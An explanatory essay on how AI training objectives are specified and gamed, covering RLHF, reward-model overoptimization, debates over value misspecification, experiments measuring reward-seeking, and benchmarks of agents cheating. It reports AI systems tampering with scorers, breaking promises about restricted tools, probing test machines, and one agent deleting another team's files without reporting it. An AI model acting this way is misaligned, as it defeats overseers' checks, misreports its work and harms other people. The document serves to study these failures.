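Consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one in 60% of comparisons, the reward model learns that the wrong answer is better, and further comparisons make that result more certain. Skalse and Abate showed that the Boltzmann model tolerates many errors about how people choose, as long as they are most likely to choose the best option, but here they are more likely to choose the wrong answer.

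These problems are in addition to the question of whether preferences are the right target. They arise even if each person has a perfectly good utility function.

### Training against the reward model

In the next stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is recognisably the standard model. The reward model supplies the objective, the training algorithm serves as the planner, and the language model is the resulting policy.

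Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If λ is the size of the penalty, the best policy under the combined objective is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ)

If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, a λ of 1 gives the better-scoring answer a probability of 73%, and a λ of 0.1 gives it 99.995%. Cross and colleagues used the same formula for the railway junction, with their optimising power *k* equal to 1/λ, so weakening the penalty has the same effect as raising *k*.

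In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2023) solved this formula for *r*, substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, and trained the language model directly on the comparisons. Their method needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the assumption about how people choose, but the finished system has no distinct component that contains the objective.

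In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised heavily for a reward model's score. Asking people to judge every result would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

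The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. When the system wrote *n* answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the curve

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one, and α and β depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to Boltzmann's). If α is 1 and β is 0.3, quality peaks when the system picks the best of about 43 answers and falls back to its starting level at about 180,000. Bigger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than stopping early.

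Those older experiments used small models, with a network's output standing in for human judgement. The rise and fall they recorded is still the clearest measurement of the pattern that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived for objectives that leave something out. Much of the newer evidence concerns agents that exploit automatic checks.

### Checkers and written principles

When the task is to write a program or do a calculation, developers can often replace the reward model with a checker that gives 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails. This avoids any assumption about how people compare answers, and much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding relies on it. But someone still has to write the checker. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the checker tests the function on three lists. A function that only recognises those three lists and returns the expected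 results gets a 1, the same as a function that can sort any list.

Most tasks have no such checker, so developers also write down what they want in ordinary language. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which the model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, called the constitution. A model then compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices, instead of people's, train a reward model. Marklund and colleagues point out that one reward function can combine such a constitution with human comparisons and counts of passed tests.

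People can read, dispute and amend a written principle, but they can't do this with a network trained on 100,000 comparisons. Training still maximises the grader's score, however, so the objective in practice is the principle as the grader network applies it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a grader's hidden traits can also reach the model it trains through the scores alone. In one comparison, the trained models moved in the grader's direction in six of eight pairs of runs. Across nine setups, no measurement taken at the start of training reliably predicted how much would transfer, so this would be hard to screen for.

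### Barnett's argument

A sentence such as "choose the more harmless answer" can now serve as an objective, which would once have seemed remarkable. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a wish-granting device whose owner wants his mother out of a burning building. When he tells it to increase her distance from the building's centre, it blows up the building. Patching the wish doesn't help much, because there is always another unintended way to satisfy its wording. Soares made a similar point about learning from examples, describing mechanical dolls that say they are happy and satisfy a learner's training data.

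Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that the language model GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. For example, if GPT-4 is given a description of the explosion and asked whether the owner got what he wanted, it will answer no. Barnett argued that developers could query this judgement and use it as a score, long before anyone had built a superintelligent machine. He concluded that any earlier writers who had expected this to be one of the hard parts of alignment should revise their views.

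Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and a superintelligent one to understand them very well. The difficulty, they said, was making the AI pursue those values.

This reply is right about motivation, but it only partly answers Barnett. He claimed that GPT-4's answers gave developers something they could use as an objective for another system, not that GPT-4 cared about people. In the standard model, getting that objective would be nearly all the work, because an engineer who has the right R simply gives it to the planner. The two sides are arguing about different steps, and the reply matters most if there is no reliable way to give a trained network an objective.

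The other main objection is that even a good judge may fail when a powerful system searches for whatever the judge rates highly. Suppose a judge correctly scores ordinary plans from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. One plan in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worthless, but the judge scores it 2. A system writes *n* plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plans considered | Chance that the chosen plan is flawed | Average true value |
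|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.00 |

This judge would be right 99.9% of the time on a random test. Good answers to moral questions are the same kind of evidence. They show how a model judges cases that people thought to ask about, but a system optimising against the model will search for other cases. The system may also write the description the model reads, and the model can condemn the explosion only if the description mentions it.

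The table also partly supports Barnett, since the judge is very useful to a system that considers only 10 plans. Developers can improve the judge as the systems it grades improve. So specifying objectives for everyday requests has turned out to be easier than the older thought experiments suggested. But Barnett's evidence doesn't establish how a judge would perform against a system much more capable than itself.

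### Reward without a goal

Whether developers can give a network an objective depends on how reinforcement learning changes the network. For example, suppose a model checks its arithmetic half the time and guesses the other half. On one problem it checks, gets the right answer, and earns a reward of 1, which is 0.5 above its average. A simple training algorithm multiplies this difference by a step size and uses the result to make checking more likely. With a step size of 1, the probability of checking rises from 50% to about 62%.

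After this update, the model is more likely to check. It hasn't stored the number 1 or learned that a reward exists, and if the developers turn the reward off, it will still check 62% of the time. An optimal planner, by contrast, would change its policy as soon as its reward function changed.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes the network as a chisel shapes stone, and that there is no general reason for the network to end up with reward as its goal. On this view, the standard model describes the training process, where the reward function R and the learning algorithm are separate pieces. The trained network is just the policy π. It may contain many tendencies, some of them goal-like, but no separate objective that someone could read or replace.

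One experiment shows that even a correct reward can produce the wrong tendency. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right and kept doing so after the researchers moved the coin.

Turner's argument doesn't settle what any particular network has learned. A language model's training text includes a lot about how developers train language models, so the model could learn to represent the grader, predict what the grader will approve, and aim for that. Something like the standard model would then reappear inside the network, with the grader's approval as the objective.

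### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The café example separated a planner from its objective by changing the value of coffee and checking whether the policy changed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

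An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically while the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers created a conflict. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbook pages. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain feature, *f*, while the developers prefer its opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f*) − (rate of *f* when the developers want *f*)

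In a simple case, *f* is a way of writing loops in Python. The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both parties, 100 points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 points for one that always follows the developers. Because both copies of the model have read about both features, using two copies helps to rule out the possibility that a model uses a feature more merely because it has read about it.

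Because capable models may recognise a test, the researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives an example in which GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences was a test, and submitted the code the user would like.

They applied the method to checkpoints, copies saved at different points while OpenAI was training its model o3 to be more capable. These checkpoints had no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

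| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The second column of percentages shows results when the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. The late checkpoint still mostly kept its promise, so it sided with the grader both when the grader favoured finishing the task and when the grader favoured keeping the promise. On 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed less.

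To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed checks. This version had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original. A second model that Redwood had trained this way, based on Kimi K2.5, differed far less from its original, which matched Redwood's impression that it had picked up the habit only weakly.

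This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, that reward only leaves habits behind, because the documents would not have changed the behavior of a network made only of habits. It doesn't refute Turner's actual claim that reward need not become a goal, because the early checkpoint had also received reward and its gap was small. Nor does a large gap show that the model values approval for its own sake. It might seek approval to avoid being modified, and the researchers' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both motives. They also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in certain situations, such as tasks that resemble its training, rather than as a fixed trait.

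The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, LessWrong, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning against checkers. The effect did not appear. This was a single attempt on a different model, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

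### Why some training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, hypothesizes that such differences may arise because reward-seeking becomes more likely as training covers more kinds of task.

Suppose a model has a trick that works in one kind of task, with a starting weight of 1 in 100, and a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, with a starting weight of 1 in a million. Each training update multiplies the weight of whatever earned the reward by 1.01. Training consists of 1,000 updates, split equally among the kinds of task. Every update strengthens the general strategy, but the trick gains only from updates on its own kind of task.

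| Kinds of task | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.021 |

With one kind of task, the trick ends up far more common than the general strategy, but with 100 kinds, the general strategy ends up more common than any single trick, even though it started out 10,000 times rarer. These numbers are invented. Any other strategy that works on every kind of task would gain in the same way, including sincerely doing what the user asked.

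Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, tries to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on real training runs. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis that varied training favours reward-seeking.

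This way of studying training treats the network as a mixture of traits whose frequencies rise and fall, so the standard model's question, "what is the objective?", is of little use. The written reward influences those frequencies, as do the choice of tasks and the model's earlier tendencies.

Even when a model clearly aims at something near reward, its exact aim is uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes motives close to reward-seeking that may be at least as plausible and that carry different risks. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that training determines a model's motives even less than it determines its actions. Developers who try to infer a model's goals from its behaviour face the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified for inferring a human's.

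If a flawed reward is compatible with good motives, developers may be able to encourage those motives directly. OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The models' improved behaviour carried over to situations unlike the training data and persisted under adversarial pressure. These results are encouraging, but they concern behaviour, and a model that had only learned that graders favour truthfulness might produce many of the same results.

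### How often agents cheat

Researchers can more easily count instances of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a check while defeating its purpose. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures from the same test.

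| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

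Every model faced the same scenarios, so the wording of the tasks can't explain why the rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The instructions left loopholes, and some models almost never used them. This supports Barnett's view, because it shows that an agent can often act on what people meant even when their instructions don't fully express it. The results also show that being able to understand what people meant doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. Gemini 3.8 Flash deleted another team's files, though it could very probably have explained why that was wrong.

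The figures are much weaker evidence of how well developers specified these models' training objectives. A low rate might mean that the training rewards were sound, that later safety training covered up their flaws, or that the model responded to signs that it was being tested. It might also reflect skill, since an agent that can do the job properly has less need for a shortcut. Small differences near the top of the table mean little because the uncertainty is large. According to Faisal, the range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

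The rates also do not measure reward-seeking. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model may have learned to skip difficult software tests by habit, without reasoning about a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model that predicts its grader will punish cheating may never cheat.

Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. The US standards institute NIST searched records of agents' work for cheating and warned that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids unreliable judges by planting loopholes in tasks, so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. The resulting count is reliable for the planted loopholes but leaves out exploits that nobody anticipated.

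Gray Swan's test compares different models on the same tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) instead varied the instructions, testing the same 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions included a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant failure.

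A better statement of the objective removed about three-quarters of the cheating, so poor specification had been a large part of the problem. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. When one loophole was closed, some agents looked for another, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test.

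These models are not unusual. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules.

A model's rate of cheating also depends on what it has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. Of the agents told that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Training had finished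 before the experiments began, so the developers' reward function was the same throughout.
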